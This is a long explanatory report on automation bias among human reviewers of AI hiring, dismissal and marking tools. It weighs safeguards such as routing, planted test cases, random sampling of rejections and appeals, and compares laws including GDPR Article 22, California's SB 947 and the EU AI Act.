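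Expertise may offer some protection. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports that explanations from a language model raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the model was right and cut it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady. An exploratory analysis in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations increased reliance mostly on wrong predictions and hardly changed overall accuracy.

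Judging first does not remove this problem. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to decide whether to hire applicants, based on ratings of their education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of how well each applicant's personality fitted the job. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating, which was the most important of the three. Everyone made a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation and could then change their decision. Their final decisions agreed with the AI in 77.3% of cases if they did not see its reasoning, and in about 81.5% if they did. A short version of the reasoning was as persuasive as a long one.

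The extra rating raised accuracy by 18.2 percentage points among people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points among those who saw the long version. Part of that difference may arise because the reasoning had already slightly improved decisions in the first half, leaving less room for improvement. But the rise in agreement is hard to defend when people know that the AI lacks the most important fact. Recruiters are in a similar position when they have spoken to an applicant and the software has no information from that conversation.

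*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found that people who decided first, and then read an explanation arguing that the AI's answer was better than theirs, relied on wrong AI advice about as much as people who had not decided first. An employer that wants reviewers to properly check the software's recommendations should probably ask its vendor to show the line of the CV behind each claim, list what the software could not read, and leave out the argument for the recommendation.

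### Warnings about errors and responsibility

Warnings are the easiest measure here to introduce. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box!*, tested two of them on 93 people, mostly psychology students, who played HR professionals. For each of two management jobs, participants had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants using a dashboard. The researchers had built three errors into each task. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could discover these errors only by looking beyond the dashboard's opening page.

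One group read basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that it was essential to check all relevant information. A third read that data protection law obliged them to verify the assessment, that they were responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
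| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Correct choices out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
| Correct choices out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |
| Own rating of the decisions, out of 5 | 3.72 | 4.26 | 4.16 |

The error warning increased checking on some measures, including checking of the detailed pages for the first job. The responsibility text had no detectable effect on checking, and neither text detectably improved the choices. Every group chose more than four of the five right applicants, so the experiment had little room to show an improvement. Half of the participants saw one overall score for each applicant and half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality, but this made no detectable difference to their choices.

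People who checked more chose better applicants, but they may simply have been more careful people. The warned group rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did, although its choices were no better. Some of the difference in ratings is harmless, since the rating included a question about whether they had considered all the information. But it could still mislead an employer that asks recruiters whether the training worked.

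Kupfer and colleagues note that earlier flight simulations did find less automation bias when people felt responsible. They suggest that responsibility may work better when people have to answer for how they decide, not only for how the decision turns out. For Nadia, that would mean explaining what she looked at in a few randomly chosen cases. If she still has 15 seconds per case, telling her that she is responsible would mainly determine who gets blamed for mistakes.

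### Fewer cases, and the right ones

A caseload limit gives a reviewer time to check. Nadia needs 75 seconds to check a case, so she can check every case only if her target is 48 an hour or lower. At that rate, a queue of 1,000 would take her almost 21 hours, compared with just over four if she confirmed everything unread. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment software, treats the presence of a human reviewer as weak evidence of oversight unless that person has the time, authority and information to correct the system.

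But more time alone does not give the reviewer a reason to do more checks. She calculated that most checks were not worth the minute they took, and a lower target does not change that. People in the flight simulator missed failures mainly when they had other tasks, so an employer should probably also set aside hours in which reviewers only review.

Routing gives reviewers more reason to check carefully by sending them the cases in which the tool is most likely to be wrong, as Texas does with low-confidence test answers. In the call-centre example, the software wrongly rejected 80 people among 1,850. If 50 of them are among the 200 rejections it was least sure about, a recruiter who reads those 200 will find an error in one file out of four, which makes checking clearly worthwhile. A random 200 would contain about nine errors. Reading 200 files takes ten hours, compared with more than 90 for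 all 1,850.

The benefit disappears if the tool's confidence has little to do with whether it is right. The software that missed the second column of the bookkeeper's CV had no data that would lower its confidence that she lacked experience. An employer can partly get around this by also selecting cases for other reasons, such as an unusual layout, a foreign qualification or a score just below the cut-off. Selecting cases could also limit the burden of cognitive forcing. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* recommends forcing only where the AI is not highly confident, though this would again miss the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

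### Planted cases

A reviewer who rarely meets an error can lose the habit of looking for one. Airport screeners have the same problem, since few bags contain weapons. Many airports use a system called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. Screeners then find out whether they caught or missed the inserted image.

Experiments show why this should help. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding rare ones. In 2013 they found that newly trained airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare. Some of the improvement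 with frequent targets comes from people being more willing to raise the alarm, which also produces more false alarms. These experiments took place under controlled conditions, and it is hard to count how many real weapons the planted images help to catch, because a missed weapon usually leaves no trace.

In Nadia's queue, the software is wrong in two of every 100 cases. If the company adds five fictitious applicants with wrong recommendations to every 100 real ones, she faces seven errors in 105 cases, or 6.7%. That is twice the 3.3% at which checking starts to save her time, provided that she loses as much time by missing a planted case as by missing a real one. The company also learns what share of errors she catches, though slowly. If she finds 10 of the first 20 planted errors, her true rate could be from roughly 30% to 70%.

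The cases planted to test a reviewer have to include wrongful rejections, since she otherwise gets no feedback on those errors. They also need to look ordinary, or she will learn to recognise them and go on confirming all the tool's other recommendations. If her manager uses them only to punish her, she may start overriding correct recommendations to be safe.

Exam boards in England use a version of this. They mix answers with agreed marks into examiners' on-screen work, and can stop an examiner whose marks differ too much from the agreed ones. These examiners mark without suggestions from software, but a school could do the same with teachers who review suggested marks. In hiring, the clearest examples are experiments such as the one by Kupfer and colleagues, which planted errors to measure reviewers' performance, not to keep working recruiters alert over months. Kupfer and colleagues also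 cite studies of simulated industrial plants in which people relied less on a tool after it had failed during their training. Experiencing a failure may therefore work better than reading a warning about one.

### Reading a sample of the rejected

None of the measures so far reaches an applicant whom the software confidently rejects and nobody reads. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, 950 people never reached the recruiter, and 65 of them were suitable. If she reads 50 of the 950, chosen at random, she should find about 3.4 suitable people. The chance that the sample contains at least one is

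1 − (885/950 × 884/949 × … × 836/901) ≈ 97%

At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours, compared with 47.5 hours for the whole pile.

A sample this small can show that there is a problem but not how large it is. If she finds three suitable people, the best estimate is 57 in the pile, but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from a dozen to about 150. A sample of 200 would narrow the range to roughly 35 to 100 and take ten hours to read. An employer that recruits often can reach that number by reading 50 after each round, as long as it does not change the software between rounds.

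The recruiter can also make mistakes. If she judges 5% of the unsuitable applicants to be suitable, she will pick about two of them along with the three who really are suitable. If she knows that the software rejected all 50, she may instead look for reasons to agree with it. The employer can reduce both problems by mixing the 50 with shortlisted applications, hiding the scores and having interviewers meet the people she picks. Aka and colleagues likewise kept the AI's reports from their final interviewers.

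The sample directly helps only the three or so people in it. The other 62 benefit if the recruiter notices a pattern and the employer corrects the software and runs the rejected applications again. The recruiter might notice, for instance, that two of the three wrote "stores" where the advertisement used "inventory".

### Following up overrides

An override log becomes useful once it includes the outcome of each override. Suppose that recruiters overrode 40 rejections and that interviewers, who did not know about the overrides, found 24 of the 40 applicants suitable. That 60% suitability rate compares with 7% among all rejected applicants and 70% on the software's shortlist, so the recruiters were choosing well. Overrides in the other direction are harder to judge, because applicants whom recruiters remove from the shortlist are not interviewed. The employer would have to interview some of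 them anyway to find out whether they were suitable.

Tracking how people use a tool can change how they use it. The figures in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) imply that workers whose reliance on AI was visible to an HR evaluator accepted about 14% fewer of the AI's recommendations than workers whose reliance was not. A recruiter who knows that her manager counts overrides may make some for show, so the employer should judge her by whether her overrides were right and never set a target for how many she makes.

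An outside auditor has less reason than the employer to want a flattering result. She can draw the random sample herself, write the planted cases and keep the answers. She should also test reviewers and software together. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends comparing at least three groups: people working alone, people who see a prediction without reasons, and people who see a prediction with reasons tied to evidence. It also recommends recording decision time, how often reviewers correct the tool and how serious the remaining errors are. Few small employers or schools could pay for such a trial, but a vendor could fund one for many customers if someone independent ran it.

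### Appeals that someone can win

An appeal is the only safeguard here that the affected person can start. It should be free, because with a fee, whether people appeal depends on their wealth as well as the strength of their case. It should also go to someone who has not seen the tool's output. If the software gave an essay 9 out of 20, the teacher hearing the appeal should mark the essay before she sees that score. She can then read the pupil's complaint and the software's reasons, and explain any difference between the two marks. The person hearing an appeal against a dismissal needs the worker's account from the start, but can still leave the software's score until last.

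People also need enough information to know that they have something to appeal. Ruth would have to see that her parsed record shows an unexplained gap. If the employer sent her the record with the rejection, she could explain the gap and have the software score her again before anybody spent time on an appeal. This would take little effort, although some applicants would add whatever they thought would raise their score.

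Job seekers seem to value procedural rights, such as the right to appeal, for more than their results. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), job seekers chose between hiring processes. They were more likely to choose a process that allowed appeals, and the value they placed on such procedural features changed little when the system made more errors. Having a human decide after AI suggestions mattered more than any of these features, and raised the chance of choosing a process by about 29 percentage points compared with AI alone. These preferences don't show that appeals or human decisions correct many mistakes.

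### Whether any time is left to save

Employers can fairly object that they bought the software to avoid all this reading. For judging first, they are largely right if it applies to every applicant. But they can save most of the time if they read everyone only where it matters and use routing and sampling elsewhere. These are the hours for 1,000 applicants, at three minutes per application and an assumed ten minutes per appeal:

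| What people read | Total hours |
|---|---|
| All 1,000 applications | 50 |
| Only the shortlist of 50 | 2.5 |
| The shortlist and the 100 most doubtful rejections | 7.5 |
| The same, plus a random 50 of the other rejections | 10 |
| The same, plus 10 planted cases | 10.5 |
| The same, plus 30 appeals | 15.5 |

With the full set of safeguards in place, recruiters keep nearly three-quarters of the time that the software saved. Judging the shortlisted applicants before seeing their scores adds little work, since recruiters have to read those applications anyway. The drawback is that most rejected applications are still not read by a person.

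The objection is weaker for dismissals because there are fewer of them. A company that dismisses 30 workers a year could spend two hours on each, or 60 hours in total, which is little compared with the harm a wrongful dismissal does to the worker.

### Using no tool, or no reviewer

Sometimes it is better not to use the tool. If a teacher spends six minutes marking each of thirty essays, then a minute comparing each mark with the software's, the comparison adds half an hour to a three-hour job. It has to improve her marking enough to justify the extra time.

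Even an employer with 1,000 applications could draw 200 at random, instead of using software to screen them all, and read those properly in ten hours. About 20 would be suitable, enough for ten vacancies. The employer would miss 80 suitable people, probably including some of the best, whereas the software missed 65. But a career gap or an odd layout would not affect anyone's chance of being drawn, and an applicant passed over in one employer's draw could be picked in another's. A draw makes sense for jobs that many applicants could do, but much less for highly specialized jobs such as surgeon.

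The opposite choice is to let the software decide alone and spend the money on appeals. An employer that did this would no longer have to pretend that someone had read every file. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, described in the trade magazine Medical Economics, gives this option some support. Combining people and AI improved results where people did better than the AI, but made them worse where the AI did better. An employer that knows its tool is more accurate than its recruiters could therefore harm applicants by adding a reviewer.

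The employer would then have to rely much more on appeals to correct wrong rejections. Suppose that a fifth of the 65 wrongly rejected applicants appeal and the reader recognises 12 of those 13 as wrongly rejected. The other 53 stay rejected, so the employer would still need to sample the rejected applications. It would also have to hear appeals before it filled the jobs, since an applicant gains little from winning one afterwards.

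The arrangement suits exam marks better. Every pupil learns her mark, the school still has her essay, and raising her mark need not lower anyone else's. It suits dismissal worst, because a worker whose pay stops on the day the software decides may be unable to wait for his appeal. A company that wanted to automate dismissals would have to keep paying him until a person had heard his appeal.

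## What the law requires of human review

A company that let software dismiss workers and had a person review only the appeals would break the law in some places but not in others. Whether a rule applies often depends on the word it uses to describe the software's role. Some rules apply only if software "solely" makes the decision, while others apply if an employer relies on it "primarily" or if it "substantially" assists a decision. An employer can sometimes avoid a rule by adding a human reviewer, even if the reviewer never changes the software's decisions.

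### Bans on decisions made only by software

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people in the EU a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let applicants ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

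These exceptions matter to the 1,850 call-centre applicants whose CVs nobody read. Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that a business with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist. 2,000 applications may not be enough, since reading them all would take 100 hours, which is expensive but possible. Even an employer that wins this argument must give a human review to anyone who asks, which in practice is an appeal.

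The same guidance says that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Uber lost on this point in Amsterdam because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a person's credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan, and it argued that the lender had made the decision. Had the court accepted this argument, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

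The reasoning applies fairly well to hiring. If a recruiter rejects everyone whom the software grades "low", the grade determines the outcome and her click does not change it. But SCHUFA produced scores on its own account, whereas a hiring vendor often works on an employer's instructions. In that case the employer would usually be responsible for complying.

The court did not say how strong the reliance has to be. A regulator would learn more from checking what information recruiters had and whether they opened it than from counting how often they followed the score. In February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company actually used their data to reach an automated result, and that giving them a formula is not enough.

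Article 22 may soon change. One of the GDPR amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the GDPR amendments were still under negotiation after a separate set of changes to the AI Act took effect in July 2026.

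The UK has already loosened its version. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main data protection provisions took effect in February 2026, replaced the general ban with permission subject to safeguards. An employer can now let software reject applicants without one of the old exceptions, as long as the employer tells them, lets them respond, and provides human intervention if they contest the decision. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

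Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Of the three recruiters who received the bookkeeper's wrongly parsed CV, the one who confirmed the rejection without opening it would clearly fail the test. The one who read about her nine years of experience and still deferred to the software would probably pass, although the bookkeeper is no better off. The test is therefore better at detecting complacency than automation bias.

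The safeguards also depend on employers knowing that the rule applies to them. Most employers in the ICO's study believed that their tools only supported decisions, and an employer that believes this has no reason to tell applicants about a right to contest automated decisions.

### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers some decisions in which a person takes part. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If an employer relies "primarily" on the system's output, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision. If that person cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for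 the decision.

The law leaves "primarily" undefined, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* predicts lawsuits over it. Suppose Tomasz, the warehouse worker whose training hours nobody recorded, works in California. His file contains three automated warnings and a note from his supervisor that he is "slow". If she wrote the note after seeing his rate, the warnings and the note amount to one piece of evidence, but the employer could present them as two and argue that the software was not the primary one.

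The law makes that argument harder to make by shifting the burden of proof. Once someone shows that an employer used such a system for the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The clause mentions disciplinary and "deactivation" decisions but not dismissals, apparently a leftover from an earlier draft. National Law Review reads it as covering dismissals too, which is surely what legislators intended.

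An employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision has to give the employee a separate written notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice states that the employer relied primarily on the software, that a person corroborated the output, that retaliation is illegal, and whom the employee can contact. The employee can also request a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about them that the software used.

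These rights would help Tomasz find the mistake. If the description listed 2,400 items and 40 hours, he would see at once that 16 hours of training were missing. But he would receive it after his dismissal, and SB 947 does not require the employer to hear an appeal. He could try to persuade the contact person, or complain to California's Labor Commissioner, who enforces the law with public prosecutors.

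The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper check takes a manager two hours at $50 an hour, it costs $100. On the penalty alone, an employer would then save money by skipping checks unless more than one violation in five led to a fine. The risk is higher than this because a civil action can also bring punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) lists reinstatement among the possible remedies. Employees cannot sue directly under SB 947, though some may try to enforce it through another California law that lets workers bring claims over labour violations.

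### A manager who rereads the log

The weakest point of SB 947 is the evidence it allows. The reviewer may corroborate a decision with personnel files, witness interviews, work samples or other supporting information, but may also use the "data that was collected or used to produce" the tool's output. PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* therefore overstates the bill when it reports that a manager must back up the software with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

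Suppose Tomasz's manager opens the log used to calculate his score, divides the items by the hours, gets the same rate as the software and confirms that he missed the target. She has checked only the arithmetic, and the training hours are still missing. On a literal reading she has complied, because she found nothing inaccurate or incomplete.

A court might disagree, because corroborating something ordinarily means supporting it with further evidence, and a number is not further evidence for itself. However, the explicit mention of the system's own data suggests that this data can count as corroboration.

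Rereading the log can help. If it records the time of every scan, she will see two whole days without any, and an attentive manager would ask why. She might also notice that the system had credited Tomasz's items to a colleague. But the log does not show the reason for a gap. In an example from National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*, software reads an employee's timecards and identifies him as chronically absent, but a reviewer learns from his file that he is on protected leave. The check works because the reviewer opens a second record, which SB 947 permits but does not clearly require.

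California's privacy agency has set a stricter test for the businesses its regulations cover, which must comply from 1 January 2027. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies whose members include Workday, describes the test in a letter opposing SB 947. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A manager who looked only at the log would not meet the second condition.

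Her employer would then be using technology that replaces human decision-making, and would have to notify its workers beforehand and usually let them opt out. Instead of the opt-out, it can offer an appeal to a person who considers what the worker submits. The privacy regulations could therefore give Tomasz the hearing that SB 947 does not. They also cover hiring, which SB 947 does not. But an employer has none of these duties if its reviewer passes all three parts of the test.

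### How the bill became narrower

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. Rubin (2025) wrote in *California Passes "No Robo Bosses" Act* that SB 7's definition of an employment-related decision covered virtually everything from hiring to schedules and training. SB 947 was originally closer to SB 7 but lost several requirements as it moved through the legislature.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
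|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Human check | A review using evaluations, files and other evidence | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly with the same data |
| Notice | Before and after use | After use | After use |
| Access to data | The last 12 months of data | A copy of the last 12 months of data | A description of the data |

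The change from an investigation to corroboration matters most for Tomasz, because an independent investigator would have had good reason to ask him what happened that week. SB 947 also leaves out contractors, so it does not help a driver whom a platform treats as self-employed, although the earlier versions were meant to protect deactivated drivers, among others.

Newsom agreed in his veto message that employers' use of these systems can harm workers (reprinted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947*, 2026). But he objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even innocuous tools and restricted the use of customer ratings, which can help reward good employees. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, welcomed the veto of what it called a "sweeping approach".

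The unions that sponsored both bills argue that software has intensified an old pressure to work faster and made it harder to see. In their statement to the committee, they and their allies cite Amazon's warehouses and a Resume Builder poll in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those let it decide alone. The case for a check before dismissal doesn't depend on such polls, because a wrongful dismissal does serious harm even if few employers automate the decision. After the signing, the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) presented SB 947 as one of several laws that ensure human control over AI at work. That description is generous, because an employer may be able to comply with the law by having someone reread a log.

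The Chamber and its allies objected that the June version would regulate low-risk tools, raise costs, and expose even the smallest employers to expensive lawsuits over any misstep. They also feared that it would discourage the use of tools that can reduce bias. The final version addresses some of these objections, because its main duties now apply only to discipline and dismissal, and legislators removed the workers' right to sue. The argument about bias is reasonable, but it is a better argument for testing the tools than for dismissing people without human review.

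BSA's objections are harder to answer. A single dismissal may now fall under several Californian rules, each with its own test of human involvement. BSA also points out that the privacy agency considered covering software that was only a "key factor" in a human decision, but chose a narrower rule after hearing that nominal reviewers would create a loophole. BSA wanted the state to see how that rule worked before adding another, but the loophole would harm workers in the meantime.

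### The EU's duty to make oversight possible

The EU's AI Act places duties on both the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Its list of high-risk systems includes software that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, monitors performance or informs decisions about promotion and dismissal. In education, the list covers software used to decide admissions, assess learning and detect cheating during tests.

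Article 14 applies mainly to the system's maker. The current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The maker must supply the system in a form that lets reviewers understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in any particular case. Where appropriate, reviewers must also be able to stop the system. The maker must also enable them to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely too much on the system, which the article calls automation bias.

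Article 14 is unusual among laws in naming a psychological tendency, automation bias, but making reviewers aware of it is a modest remedy. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, a warning about errors led people to check more but did not detectably improve their choices. A vendor could put a similar warning on the dashboard and claim to have dealt with automation bias. The rest of Article 14 can do more, for instance if "correctly interpret" means that a recruiter must be able to tell a weak match from a CV that the software failed to read.

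Article 26 requires the employer or school that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using such a system on them. If regulators take "support" to include time, it could be the most useful of these requirements, because Nadia cannot check a case in 15 seconds however competent she is. But neither article specifies how long a review should take or requires a person to read each case. An employer whose trained recruiter reads only the shortlist could probably comply, even though nobody reads the rejected applications.

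Article 14 requires two people to separately check certain biometric identifications, such as a facial recognition match, before anyone acts on them. Legislators chose not to require the same for dismissals.

The Act does not generally cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would not cover a knock-out question or an age limit like the one alleged against iTutorGroup, although discrimination law still applies. A system on the high-risk list can also lose that status if it performs a narrow procedural task, and the preamble's example is turning unstructured data into structured data. A vendor might say that this describes a CV parser sold separately, and the bookkeeper's trouble began with a parser. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so software that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

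None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for employment and education to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their makers change the design significantly, with a later deadline for public authorities. An employer could therefore keep using an unchanged tool for years. The amendments also weakened the general duty to train staff. According to White & Case, organisations once had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy and now must take measures to support it.

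The stated purpose of the delay is to give businesses time to implement technical standards, many of which are still unfinished. The hard part for human oversight will be deciding what counts as effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses this problem, including the use of empirical evaluations. A checklist can confirm that a recruiter attended a course and has an override button, but testing whether she catches wrongful rejections would require something like planting some among her cases.

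### Platform workers in the EU

The EU has stricter rules for people who work through platforms such as Uber. The Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, even if the platform offers an appeal afterwards. These protections also cover self-employed workers, whom SB 947 leaves out.

The platform must give written reasons for such a decision no later than the day it takes effect. The worker can discuss it with a contact person and request a review, and the platform must respond within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or pay compensation. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how its automated systems affect individual workers.

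The directive also requires reviewers to have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and it bars the platform from dismissing or disciplining them for doing so. A reviewer like Nadia has a reason to agree with the software because she risks blame if she overrides it, and none of the other laws here deals with that risk so directly. The directive would not protect her from a target that leaves no time to disagree, unless a regulator decided that such a target takes away her authority in practice.

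Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A driver in a country that missed the date can't simply rely on the directive against a private platform, because directives bind states. He can still use the GDPR, as the drivers in Amsterdam did, and ask a court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### Notices, audits and discrimination

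American rules on hiring mostly require employers to disclose or test their tools. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law does not require anyone to read the applications.

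The audit compares how often the tool selects different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

In the earlier example, the software shortlisted 10% of suitable applicants over 40 and 52% of suitable younger ones, a ratio of about 0.19. A New York audit would not reveal this, because it must cover sex, race and ethnicity but need not cover age or disability. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, though the figures might help someone sue for discrimination.

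The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that says its recruiters weigh the score among several other factors can conclude that it needs no audit. Adding a reviewer, even an inattentive one, may therefore mean that the tool is never tested.

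Compliance appears to be poor. In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that, of 391 employers they examined, 18 had published an audit and 13 had published a notice. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had decided that it did not cover them. In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. The responsible department had received only two complaints in two years. It had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls to the city's helpline about the law, and three-quarters of them did not reach the right place.

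The low number of complaints is unsurprising. An employer that skips the audit may also skip the notice, and its applicants then will not know they have anything to complain about. A regulator that waits for complaints will mostly miss these employers.

Illinois regulates these tools through its discrimination law. HB 3773, in effect since 1 January 2026, bans employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, or from using zip codes as a proxy for them. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for decisions such as hiring, discipline and dismissal. The state's Department of Human Rights handles complaints. California added similar regulations in October 2025. According to BSA, these also require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and treat testing for bias as potentially relevant evidence in a discrimination case, so an employer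 could cite its own audits.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. The original version gave people affected by a high-risk system a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Legislators postponed the law's start from February to June 2026 and have since revised it, so descriptions of the 2024 text may no longer match what employers must do.

The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so blocking one requires a court ruling or an act of Congress. National Law Review described California as acting "amid federal inaction" when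 Newsom signed SB 947.

Trump had also told federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to disparate impact, the theory behind the claim against Workday. The statutes remain in force, and private plaintiffs can still use them. But applicants are now less likely to get help from the EEOC, so state agencies matter more.

### What students can rely on

Most of these rules protect workers. SB 947 covers California school districts only as employers, so it would not protect a pupil whose essay a district marked with software. If a district dismissed a teacher mainly because of a value-added score, it would have to corroborate the decision and describe her data on request, unless her union had agreed to waive the law in exchange for other protection.

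Students in Europe have more protection. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to schools and universities, and a failed course or an expulsion could well count as a significant effect. But students can also fall outside the article, because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. When England used a model to calculate grades in 2020, Ofqual maintained that this was not automated decision-making because teachers and exam board staff took part, although teachers could not change the model's output.

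The AI Act's duties on systems used for marking and admissions will apply from December 2027. Its wording on cheating refers to monitoring students during tests, which fits webcam software better than a detector that checks essays written at home. A university might argue that such a detector is not on the high-risk list, and a student might reply that it is, because it helps to evaluate her learning. Since February 2025, the Act has banned most systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces.

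American students depend mainly on older rules. Public universities must give students due process before expelling them, while private ones must usually follow their own procedures, the rule under which Orion Newby won his case. Federal law lets students ask for corrections to inaccurate records but not for a different judgement of their work. Among California's recent laws, AB 1159 bans education technology companies from using student data to build AI models, according to PYMNTS, and the California Federation of Labor Unions lists two that stop AI from replacing staff in public schools and faculty at the state university. None of these gives a pupil the right to have a teacher reread an essay that software marked.

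### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who is covered | What triggers the duty | What the reviewer must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (in force) | Anyone in the EU, including applicants, workers and students | A significant decision based solely on automated processing | Intervene on request, with the power to change the result | Data protection authorities and courts |
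| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (in force) | Anyone whose data the UK rules protect | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Intervene if the person contests the decision | ICO and courts |
| California's SB 947 (from 1 July 2027) | Employees | Discipline or dismissal based primarily on software | Corroborate the decision, possibly with the same data | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
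| California's privacy regulations (compliance from 1 January 2027) | Applicants, employees and contractors of covered businesses | A significant decision without human involvement | On appeal, consider the output, other information and the person's own evidence | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from 2 December 2027) | Applicants, workers and students | Use of a high-risk AI system | Oversee the system with competence, training, authority and support | National authorities |
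| Platform Work Directive (national laws due by 2 December 2026) | Platform workers, including the self-employed | Automated monitoring or decisions | Make every decision to suspend or end an account, and answer requests for review | Data protection authorities and courts |
| New York City's Local Law 144 (in force) | Candidates for jobs and promotions | A tool that substantially assists or replaces discretion | Nothing; the employer owes an audit and a notice | City's consumer and worker protection department |
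| Illinois's HB 3773 (in force) | Applicants and employees | Use of AI in employment decisions | Nothing; the employer must give notice and avoid discrimination | Department of Human Rights and courts |
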